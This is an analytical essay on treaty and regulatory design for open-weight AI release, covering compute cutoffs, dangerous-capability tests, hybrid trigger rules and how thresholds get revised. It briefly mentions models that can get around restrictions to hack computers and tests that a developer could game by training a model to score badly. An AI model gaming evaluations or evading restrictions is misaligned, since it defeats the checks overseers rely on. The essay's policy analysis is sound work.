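Amodei argued for testing as an alternative to a ban in a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering barring US companies from using Chinese open models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that a ban on business use would do nothing to prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are rarely the ones likely to carry out attacks. He asked for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such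 as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei's main argument is that nobody should assume in advance whether broad access would help attackers or defenders more. The industry letter on open weights claims that it helps defenders. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while vaccines and treatments would take years. A pre-release test can show whether a model would help such an attacker, but not whether broad access would help defenders even more, because that is a question about society.

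Testing open and closed models "alike" could mean removing the safeguards from both, which would make the rule as severe on hosted models as PauseAI's would probably be. It could also mean taking into account safeguards that users can't remove, which would make the rule much stricter for open models. Amodei's statement doesn't make clear which he means, and it gives no pass mark. The second reading fits better with his remark that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open models. It would also favour companies that sell closed models, including his own, although he says that protection from competition has never been his goal. The difference in risk is real, so this advantage is no reason to dismiss the rule, but it is another argument for independent testers.

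Amodei adds that the tests would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. His proposal would then need most of the institutions and procedures of a treaty. It would also need a way to decide which models are "sufficiently capable" before anyone has tested them, and compute is the obvious measure to use.

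### Definitions that list traits

A law can also name forbidden traits without specifying a test for them. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and that the bill would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place. It is an American bill, not an international agreement, but it would make it US policy to seek one.

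Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition includes systems that people can "easily" modify to reach that level. This suits open weights well, because it covers what a model could become after publication. But the summary gives no measure of "easily". OpenAI's hypothetical attacker spent at least a million dollars, and a court would have to decide whether a modification on that scale counts as easy.

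The bill goes further by banning "precursor" characteristics, which it defines as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in a libertarian magazine, reports that the bill lists six and makes it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The article argues that this covers systems already in use, and the sponsors' own press release is good evidence for that. They wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed characteristic.

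The sponsors might reply that they want to stop current development anyway, but the bill also forbids possession, so it would apply to every downloaded copy of an open model, as Miotti's treaty would. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and according to Reason the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

Lists of traits have an advantage over tests, because a developer can't train a model to score badly on a trait and the law doesn't need rewriting whenever a benchmark becomes outdated. But they don't specify how capable a model must be. In OpenAI's study, gpt-oss did well on hacking puzzles meant for high-school students but failed on every simulated network unless it had hints. A judge couldn't tell whether that model has a trait such as "the ability to hack into computers", but could tell whether it reached a set pass mark on a named cyber range.

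## Combining compute and evaluation in one rule

A compute count doesn't measure what a student model has learned from its teacher, and dangerous-capability evaluations are too slow and costly to run in full on every model someone wants to publish. A hybrid trigger uses both measures. Drafters can combine them in four main ways, and the choice matters most for small models and unclear test results.

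### Four rules and a borderline model

Suppose a treaty's release clause includes both a cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP and the biological test described earlier, which measures whether a model doubles novices' success at laboratory work.

Under a filter rule, testers must examine every model above a compute cutoff, and the developer may publish such a model only if it passes the test. A presumption rule treats every model above the cutoff as dangerous and forbids its release unless the developer proves otherwise. An either rule prohibits release if a model exceeds the cutoff or fails the test, while a both rule prohibits release only if the model does both.

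A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP might have a laboratory trial that neither shows a doubling nor rules one out, as happened in the trial by Hong and colleagues. The either rule prohibits the model's release on compute alone. The presumption rule also prohibits it, because the developer has not proved the model safe. The both rule permits release, since there is no proof that the model is dangerous. Under the filter rule, the outcome depends on the clause's terms for inconclusive results. If those terms block release until testers rule out a doubling, the filter works much like a presumption, except that the testers have to produce the evidence instead of the developer.

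The developer could also have stopped training at 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 18% less compute, and the model would be nearly as capable. Only the "either" rule would still apply. The other three have no effect below the cutoff, so a developer can avoid them by making the run slightly smaller.

### Four invented models

The table shows the result of applying each rule to four invented models, assuming that tests are always accurate and that the "either" rule requires every developer to have its model tested.

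| Model | Filter rule | Presumption rule | Either rule | Both rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and weak: 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, spent on poor data | Release after a test | Release once the developer proves it safe | Wrong prohibition | Release |
| Large and dangerous: 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, spent on good data | Prohibition | Prohibition | Prohibition | Prohibition |
| Small and dangerous: 5 × 10²³ FLOP, with a very capable teacher | Wrong release, with no test | Wrong release, with no test | Prohibition after a test | Wrong release |
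| Small and harmless: 5 × 10²² FLOP, from a university | Release | Release | Release after a test | Release |

If tests are reliable, the "filter", "presumption" and "both" rules give the same results. All three wrongly allow the release of the small, dangerous model. The "either" rule prohibits that model, but it also wrongly prohibits the large, weak one and makes the university pay for a test it didn't need.

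The rules that agree in the table give different results when tests are inconclusive. Suppose developers want to publish 100 models above the cutoff, ten of which are dangerous, and the tests are inconclusive for 30% of each kind. That leaves 3 dangerous models and 27 harmless ones in doubt. The presumption rule blocks all 30, including the 27 harmless models, while the both rule allows all 30, including the 3 dangerous ones. The presumption rule is therefore better if one wrong release does more harm than nine wrong prohibitions, which is very likely for models that help people make biological weapons. The developers of the 27 harmless models can also apply again when tests improve.

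### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is the clearest example of a filter rule among the international proposals. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, the idea first appeared in an opinion piece in *Time*. Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Observatory, set out the treaty's provisions in their 2025 paper.

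The treaty would set a compute cutoff but doesn't specify the number. Government AI safety institutes would choose the figure and decide how to count compute, and they could add other measures. The rules would ideally cover both civilian and military models, and the paper describes US and Chinese participation as essential. Several earlier proposals would let an international laboratory build models that no one else may build, but this treaty has no such exemption.

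Every model above the cutoff would undergo evaluations and red-teaming during development, at intervals the institutes approve. The institutes or other public bodies would run some of these tests with "grey or white box" access, meaning they could examine some or all of the model's inner workings. The fullest access includes the weights and the ability to fine-tune them. A release clause should require that level of access.

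The treaty also requires audits of the developer, and accredited private firms could perform them. A security audit checks whether outsiders or employees could steal the model. A governance audit covers the company's procedures for managing risk and its "safety culture", meaning whether employees really treat safety as a priority. The International Atomic Energy Agency assesses safety culture at nuclear plants by visiting, reading documents and interviewing staff.

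Security and governance audits differ in their value for open release. Good security is essential to any rule that keeps weights private. Good governance makes a company more likely to test honestly and to respond well to problems with a hosted model, but it does little to make published weights safer because it doesn't bind the people who download them. A good governance audit should therefore not offset a poor test result when a developer wants to publish the weights.

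The proposal by Scholefield and colleagues is unclear about whether development must pause when an institute's results are inconclusive. It says that the institutes "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", whether from loss of control, other malfunctions or malicious use, which suggests that work should stop if they are not convinced. But the next sentence requires states to pause development if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, so work could continue after an inconclusive result. Treaty negotiators would have to choose between these readings, and the first is much safer for open release.

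The paper doesn't define an unacceptable risk, but the institutes could demand a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risks are below a stated level. The paper's example of such a level is the US nuclear regulator's goal of keeping the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI model with much confidence, and the paper quotes the UK's institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. If institutes took "convinced" literally, they might approve very few large models.

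Like the MIRI draft, the treaty restricts development but has no clause on publishing weights, so it would not stop a company that had to pause from publishing its partly trained model. Negotiators could close this gap by forbidding release until the institutes have approved the exact version to be published.

Countries would also have to accept each other's test results, because an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country. This could be difficult between rivals. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. American negotiators would probably be reluctant to let a Chinese institute alone decide whether a Chinese company's model was safe to publish, and Chinese negotiators would probably be just as reluctant to let an American institute decide for American models. Joint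 testing would be more credible but would expose more of each company's secrets.

### What earlier proposals did

Scholefield and colleagues based the treaty on a review of proposals made since 2023. Besides the proposals by Miotti and PauseAI, the review covers a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues to certify countries that follow international standards, and a framework convention by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues. The table gives the thresholds that the review reports, in FLOP unless otherwise noted.

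| Proposal | Regulation begins | Only an international laboratory may build the model | Nobody may build the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | None listed |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | None listed | None listed |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | None listed | None listed |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | None listed | Above "tolerable" risk | "Unacceptable" risk, until safeguards are adequate |

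These figures are mostly lower than those in domestic law. President Biden's executive order on AI required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would initially have used the same threshold.

PauseAI's threshold combines a model's number of parameters with whether developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4, though PauseAI admits that capabilities are hard to predict and that the capability criterion may be hard to enforce. Other researchers have suggested adding the model's architecture or the quality of its training data. Heim and Koessler object that architecture is hard to quantify and that data quality has no standard measure. They also think that a parameter count adds little, since it rises with training compute and is harder to monitor.

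The review also describes a disagreement about who bears the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that does badly on a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. He assumes that governments will have to prove danger, so he wants tests whose results would persuade policymakers and the public. Miotti argues that developers should provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries do. Ideally, they would show that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but Miotti accepts that this isn't possible yet.

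A presumption rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Miotti wants, while a rule that requires both thresholds to be met puts it on the government. Righetti's observation is useful under either rule because it means a cheap test can clear many models. If a model does badly on biology questions even after thorough elicitation, testers hardly need a laboratory trial and can save the expensive tests for models that do well.

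### MIRI's power to pause a run

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on compute, but it also uses evaluation below the upper threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and the agreement's technical body can monitor them. If the body finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can pause that run, or every run of the same kind, until it considers them safe.

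Above 10²² FLOP, the draft works like an either rule. It prohibits any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a smaller run can be stopped if there is evidence of dangerous capabilities. The second condition could catch the small and dangerous model in the table, which took 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

The power to pause is better suited to training than to release, because a pause order applies to a training run and so can't cover a finished model. Some abilities may become apparent only in the last stage of training, or months later when someone finds a better way to elicit them. Article IV gives the technical body no power to forbid publication at that point. The term "worrisome" is also undefined, which lets the body respond to unexpected dangers, but a company could reasonably complain that it couldn't have known what to avoid. The United States and China can each veto the body's decisions, so either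 could protect one of its own companies from a pause.

A drafter could adapt this by letting the technical body block the release of any model it is entitled to monitor, at any time until the weights are public. For most models, the body would decide using named tests with fixed pass marks. A temporary hold of, say, 90 days could deal with dangers the tests don't cover.

### The EU AI Act's presumption

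The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties, not a ban, on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

According to the European Commission's guidelines, a developer should estimate the total compute before starting its large training run. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can argue, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page, that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training isn't complete. It bears the burden of proof, and must comply with the extra duties while the Commission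 decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

Much of this would suit a release ban. The Commission does not accept a developer's safeguards as a reason to exclude a model, which is the right approach for published weights. Keeping the duties in place during a dispute is also sensible, and a release ban could do the equivalent by keeping the weights private until the regulator decides.

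A release ban needs a fixed level of dangerous capability, so treaty drafters should not copy the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. The Act defines them as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission says this is not a fixed level. If better models appeared, a model that could help someone make a weapon might no longer count, although it would be just as dangerous. Drafters also have no reason to let a release ban rely on forecasts, because a model is finished by the time it is released.

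The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and compute. Designation could catch a small but dangerous model that a compute presumption misses. But in such a case it takes effect only when the Commission informs the developer, which may be too late if the weights have already been published.

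The Commission also seems to give designation low priority. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, describes an internal document in which the Commission de-prioritised further rules on the designation criteria. The part of the Act that could cover small but dangerous models may therefore be the least developed.

Passing 10²⁵ FLOP also affects what developers of open models must do. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, developers of open-source models normally don't have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they lose this exemption if the model has systemic risk. They may still publish the weights, but they must then also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, as developers of closed models do.

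The exemption depends on the licence as well as the availability of the weights. If the licence forbids commercial use or redistribution, the developer doesn't qualify, even if anyone can download the model. This makes sense for a rule that rewards openness, but it would be a mistake in a release ban, which should depend only on whether outsiders can get the weights.

The Act's presumption also usefully carries over to the new version when someone changes a systemic-risk model so much that the law treats them as its new provider. A treaty could extend this to distillation by presuming that the student of a model above the cutoff is dangerous, however little compute was used to train the student. Regulators would need to set a minimum amount of distillation, or almost every new model would count as a student.

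It is too early to judge how well the presumption works when a developer resists it. The Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines on August 2, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

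### Anthropic's June 2026 framework

Amodei called for tests of all "sufficiently capable" models but did not say how to identify them. A month earlier, his company had proposed one way to do so in its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), addressed mainly to the US government. The framework would regulate developers that develop models taking more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

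These developers would have to test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results when they release a significantly more capable model, and publish a broader risk report every six months. At least one independent evaluator would regularly examine their models and publish a review.

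Anthropic is less definite about blocking dangerous models and offers policymakers options. A government agency could act if a developer failed to publish required reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked enough time or access. It could also act if assessments found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards active. The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on access to models already in use. To prevent overreach, the law could require the agency to go to court and forbid it from relying on its own assessment of the risk.

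This is closest to a rule that requires both conditions, because the agency can block a model on grounds of risk only if the developer exceeds the compute cutoff and someone finds a danger. It is stricter than a pure version of that rule in one respect, since failing to test is also a violation.

The financial condition protects small companies and universities, but it doesn't suit open release. By MIRI's cost estimate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $10 million, only 1% of the research spending that brings a developer under the framework. If the large and dangerous model in the table came from a company with $100 million in revenue and $300 million in research spending, the framework wouldn't apply, and the company could publish the weights. People could do as much damage with them as if a richer company had published them. A company's size matters more to risk when the company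 hosts the model, because a large company usually serves more users.

The remedies also suit hosted models better, because nobody can limit access to weights once they are published. The developer obligations include no separate rule for open weights, so an agency would have to block the release beforehand, but the framework mostly provides for action after the agency finds a violation.

Anthropic accepts that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. Until then, its framework would not cover a small but dangerous model, even one trained by a very rich company, unless that company had also developed a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

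### Choosing a rule for open release

Because releasing weights is irreversible, the best rule above the compute cutoff is to presume that a model is too dangerous to release unless its developer shows otherwise. This keeps weights private when the evidence is missing or unclear. It also lets a developer prove that a large model is weak, which is impossible under a rule that bans release if a model exceeds either the compute or the evaluation threshold. Developers who train models this large can generally afford to pay for the tests. If the tests cost a million dollars, the computing budget OpenAI assumed for a hypothetical attacker, they would add about a tenth to the computing cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run.

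The same burden would be much harder to justify below the cutoff. The seven-billion-parameter student model in the earlier distillation example took 4.2 × 10²² FLOP to train, which would cost about $42,000 by MIRI's estimate. A million-dollar test would cost more than twenty times as much. A pure "either" rule would therefore end most open publication by universities and small companies, even though nearly all their models would pass.

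But a presumption alone misses small but dangerous models, so a treaty also needs a way to test a few of them. It could set a floor, perhaps MIRI's 10²² FLOP, and require anyone who wants to publish a model between the floor and the cutoff to notify the regulator first. The notice would state the compute used, any teacher models, and the model's scores on a short set of benchmarks after fine-tuning. Low scores would normally clear the model. If the scores were high or a teacher model was above the cutoff, the regulator could require a full test and pay for it when the developer was small. This borrows designation from the AI Act but applies it before publication.

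Small developers would still lose some time and money. They would have to learn to fine-tune for the benchmarks or use a public testing service, and they would wait a few weeks before each release. That might be too much of a burden for someone who makes frequent small changes to an open model, so minor updates to an approved model should need no new notice. Dangerous models would go untested if they fell below the floor or if their developers lied in the notice.

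The clause also has to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. The developer of a model below the cutoff should then be free to publish it, because otherwise an understaffed regulator could stop small developers from releasing anything. The weights of a model above the cutoff should stay private until the regulator decides, and the developer should have the right to ask a court to order a decision.

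## Deciding who may change the threshold

The cutoff, the floor and the pass marks in such a rule will need revising as AI develops, so a treaty must specify who may revise them and what happens if those people disagree. In the most detailed draft, the old number stays in force if they disagree. As methods improve, an unchanged training-compute cutoff permits more capable models every year.

### Numbers in the text and numbers in an annex

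Drafters can write the threshold into the main text of the treaty. Changing it then takes an amendment, which normally binds only the states that accept it. In the United States, an amendment would usually need the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Requiring an amendment protects the threshold from hasty changes, but the process can take years.

The alternative is to put the number in an annex and let a smaller body revise it. Governments agree to the procedure once, when they join, and accept later numbers without ratifying each one. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works roughly like this, because it left inspection details to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They expect a real AI agreement to treat many of their numbers the same way. Their cutoffs are in Article II, among the definitions, but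 other articles let the technical body change them, so in practice they work like numbers in an annex.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sends every change to its lists of chemicals through a simplified procedure, however important the change is. A clause on thresholds should do the same. Otherwise, a government that dislikes a change could reasonably argue that it is too important for that procedure, because a number that determines which models a whole industry may publish is more than a technical detail.

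### A council of two

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a change usually starts with a test. Article XIII lets the technical body evaluate any model trained lawfully under the agreement to find out what a given amount of compute can now produce. The body would look for progress that the research restrictions failed to stop, and for new ways of getting more out of old models, such as better prompts. If the results show that a cutoff is out of date, the body's Director-General proposes a new one.

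The proposal then goes to the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. The draft is ambiguous about whether the council must approve the change. Under Article XIV, the technical body may change definitions "subject to the Executive Council's veto power", which suggests that a new number takes effect unless a member objects. Article III lets the body only propose changes and requires consensus for all "proactive" council decisions, which suggests that both members must approve. If one government is slow to respond, the change can take effect under the first reading but not under the second. The articles also set no deadline for a veto.

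When waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change a training cutoff, the size limit on unmonitored chip clusters, or the boundaries of restricted research. These changes lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them, and either council member can refuse.

The draft leaves unclear whether a member could use its general veto over the technical body to cancel an urgent change before the thirty days are up. It also does not forbid the Director-General to issue the same change again on day 31. A Director-General who did this every month could keep a cut to the threshold in force indefinitely. The council presumably needs consensus to dismiss anyone, so a member that favoured the cut could block the Director-General's dismissal. Negotiators should settle both points, because they determine whether the emergency power is temporary or can be used to bypass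 the veto.

Thirty days is also too short for some changes. The draft initially gives states 120 days to find their large clusters and move them into monitored facilities. If the Director-General later lowered the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100-equivalents to 4, the change would lapse long before states had finished moving the smaller clusters.

Changing the purpose of an article or the governance structure requires an amendment, which takes effect once the council members agree. Either government can block an amendment or a technical change, so the usual difference between the two almost disappears. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus for amendments protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it, and that having few deciders makes it easier to adapt. The first argument is sound, but a veto also lets either government block changes that would strengthen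 the agreement.

An earlier version gave no country a veto. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, posted on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a 15-member council. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and ten go to countries elected for two-year terms. The Director-General has the same thirty-day emergency power, but if the council doesn't reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six votes could make a cut to the threshold permanent, even if the United States and China both opposed it.

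This version would make a threshold much easier to lower, and it still treats the numbers differently from the main text, which can't be amended if any state votes against the change. But it is hard to imagine either government letting six other countries decide what its companies may train. The later draft says decision-making power should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities", which is probably why the council shrank to two.

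### When one member blocks a cut

Suppose the later draft has been in force for two years. The technical body tests a model that a company trained lawfully with 4 × 10²³ FLOP, and finds that after fine-tuning it gives a non-expert substantial help towards a biological weapon. The Director-General immediately cuts the upper threshold from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP. One of the two council members supports the cut, but the other doubts the test and has a company planning a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP. It withholds approval, and on day 31 the threshold returns to 10²⁴ FLOP.

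With 1,000 H100s working at 40% of their rated speed, the company would need about 23 days for its training run. The emergency cut would have delayed the run by a month, and the company could publish the weights before the end of the second month. If the council changed its mind in the third month, it would be too late to prevent their release.

The member that wanted the cut could still impose the lower limit alone, though. Inspectors from both countries must approve every run above 10²² FLOP, so that member could refuse each run above 3 × 10²³ FLOP, including those on the other member's territory. The other member could retaliate by refusing runs it would otherwise have approved. If each refused every run, nobody could train anything above 10²² FLOP, which neither wanted. That threat might push them towards a compromise, or it might wreck the agreement.

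So a veto on lowering the upper threshold does limited damage, at least while inspectors are willing to use their power. A veto on lowering the 10²² threshold is more serious because nobody inspects runs below it, so a member that wanted a cut has no other way to restrict them. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, a rate MIRI has cited, then in a little over four years a run just below 10²² FLOP would produce what 10²⁴ produces today. The limits on research are meant to prevent this, but the case for a cut would arise because those limits had failed.

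Neither the cut nor the inspectors could stop the model that caused the alarm from being published, because it has already been trained. A release clause could stop it. If the members disagreed, the treaty could still let an urgent cut in the training threshold lapse after thirty days, but keep an urgent cut in the release threshold in force until both agreed to lift it.

This would restrict the member that opposes the cut less, because its companies could still train models and sell access to them. It would also let one government and a sympathetic Director-General hold back publication for a long time. To reduce that risk, the treaty could limit an urgent cut to, say, a factor of three and end it after a year unless new tests confirmed the danger. Wrongly holding back a model for a year would harm the people who would have used it, but they could still get it afterwards.

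### How the other drafts handle changes

| Draft | Who may change the threshold | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | The old number stays |
| If Anyone Builds It | Technical secretariat, with the approval of a 15-member council | A majority decides after 24 hours |
| Miotti | Yearly conference of member states, later an international agency | No voting rule |
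| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes | No voting rule |
| AI Futures Project | Governments, mainly those of the United States and China | Their leaders bargain |

Article III of Miotti's 2023 treaty requires states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper threshold, and it acknowledges that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. The treaty's summary adds that both thresholds will need to be lowered. But the article doesn't specify how the states at the meeting make decisions. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment doesn't bind a member that hasn't accepted it, so a country that rejected a lower figure could keep the cutoff of 10²⁴ FLOP and let its companies openly release models up to that limit.

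Article VI would eventually have an international agency adjust both thresholds. The states promise only to negotiate in good faith to create the agency, so the treaty could be in force for years without it. In the meantime, a worried country could adopt stricter rules at home, which Article XI expressly permits. Those rules would restrict its own developers but would not keep out weights published elsewhere.

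In the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the AI safety institutes that choose the threshold would also revise it. Institutes that test models every month would have good evidence and could act quickly. Speed matters because Heim and Koessler, as reported by Scholefield and colleagues, want thresholds revised as often as every couple of months. But Scholefield and colleagues don't explain how the institutes would decide together. If each institute set the threshold for its own country, the most permissive one would in effect set the limit on open release for all of them. If they all had to agree, each would have a veto. Countries without an institute would have no say unless they shared a regional one, which the paper mentions as an option for testing models.

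AI 2040: Plan A describes a dispute without setting a rule for resolving it. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model gain new abilities while in use. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban because they judge a model's safety by studying it before deployment. The two presidents argue and threaten each other by telephone until China agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. In general, countries in the scenario ban a training practice everywhere once most of them, weighted by "bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

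In the forum exchange with the AI Futures Project, the critic objected that this is hardly a decision procedure. The critic thought an international agreement is meant to narrow what countries bargain over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute rules are supposed to do. The lack of a clear procedure is especially awkward in Plan A because each side could disable the other's AI chips, and would want to know how they would settle a disagreement before either did so. The critic also doubted that the omission was an accident, since a tie-breaking rule acceptable to either Washington or Beijing would tend to be unacceptable to the other.

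One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had made the right choice. The author invited the critic to propose a better structure, and argued that public research and the mutual threat to chips would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came. The critic answered that officials would be reluctant to sign because, unlike a missile launch, which is plain to both sides, the sign of danger would be the judgment of a panel of experts who often disagree.

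The author is probably right that this would be better than no agreement, but the reply doesn't address what happens by default. In the scenario, continual learning stays legal until someone persuades China to ban it, so delay favours the side that sees no danger. Plan A's general ceiling has the opposite default. It limits capability instead of compute, and the two governments raise it together, so models stop getting more capable if they can't agree. Deadlock over such a ceiling is much safer than deadlock over a FLOP limit, provided the tests behind the ceiling are good.

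### Four working procedures

Article I of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty sets a 150-kiloton limit, which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could change alone. In 1990 they replaced the treaty's verification protocol but kept the limit. A fixed limit suited them because a kiloton measures the explosion itself, and 150 kilotons was as destructive in 1990 as in 1974. A FLOP measures only the computation that goes into a model, so copying this design would set a fixed limit on computation when the aim is to limit capability.

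The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is much easier to tighten. Article 2 lets the members "adjust" the limits on substances the protocol already covers. They must first try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds even the members that voted against it. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which countries ratify separately.

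The original protocol would have had industrialised countries halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They have made such decisions by consensus, so the option of a vote has probably mattered mainly by discouraging countries from holding out. The chemical industry's work on substitutes also helped. A company that depends on large open models has no obvious substitute, so its government would resist a stricter threshold more strongly.

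An AI treaty could make the same distinction by treating a lower cutoff as an adjustment and requiring an amendment for a new kind of restriction, such as a first ban on publishing weights. The timetable would have to be shorter, because even an uncontested adjustment takes about a year under the existing procedure. Members must receive the proposal six months before the meeting, and the change normally takes effect six months after they are notified of the decision.

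Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out two procedures for changing the treaty. An amendment fails if a single state votes against it. For technical changes to the annexes, including the lists of chemicals, the convention's Executive Council makes a recommendation, and a proposal it supports passes if no state objects within 90 days. If one does, the proposal goes to the conference of all members, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if there is no consensus. An objection therefore leads to a vote, whereas in the MIRI draft it blocks the change. Scher and colleagues mention Article XV and suggest adding similar language to their own draft. The vote after an objection would be the most valuable part to borrow.

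The convention is also slow to change. After a former Russian spy was poisoned in England in 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed that October to list the Novichok family of nerve agents. The members agreed in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, about twenty months after the proposal, which is long enough for several generations of AI models to appear.

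The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers granted by the EU's legislators. Article 51 of the Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. (Scholefield and colleagues describe the power as belonging to the EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission.) The Commission consults national experts before adopting a change. The change then takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. An objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments, so no single country can block a change.

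This model is the most attractive for speed, because a change passes if no one objects. But the regulator may not use its power. In April 2026 the threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP, although MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed it by 2025. The EU's members also share a parliament and courts, and the legislators can revoke the delegation at any time. The United States and China have no comparable arrangement with each other, and would be unlikely to give an independent body as much freedom.

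### Who gets a vote

The people who know most about a threshold often have something to gain from where it is set. Under Miotti's treaty, the agency that adjusts the thresholds would also research very powerful AI, so its staff might favour limits that suited their own work. National safety institutes belong to governments that want their companies to succeed, and they rely on those companies for access to models. In the MIRI draft, the council appoints the Director-General for four years and can renew the appointment once. A Director-General who wanted a second term would hesitate to propose lowering a threshold if either government disliked the idea. A single, longer term would remove that incentive.

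Published evidence would also help. The Montreal Protocol requires its members to consult panels of experts at least every four years, and the panels' reports are public. The MIRI draft keeps test results confidential by default, and the Director-General releases details only if doing so may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. There are good reasons to keep some results secret, since a report on how a model helps people make weapons could be dangerous. But a government asked to give up open models will want more than an assurance. The technical body could publish the score, the pass mark and the amount of compute without publishing the questions or the model's answers.

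Who may change the threshold matters most to countries outside the council, some of which train open models and many more of which rely on them. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, these countries can recommend amendments, but the council need not adopt them. The council may invite selected countries to take part in its debates, and all members may attend a review conference every three years. Countries outside the council have no vote, but an amendment takes effect for everyone when the council agrees to it. A country that objects could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment.

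Such a country might reasonably fear a threshold that suits the two governments with the largest closed models. If those governments lowered the limit on release but not on training, their companies could keep selling access to models that nobody else could download. The evidence might justify the lower limit, but the excluded country would have no way to check.

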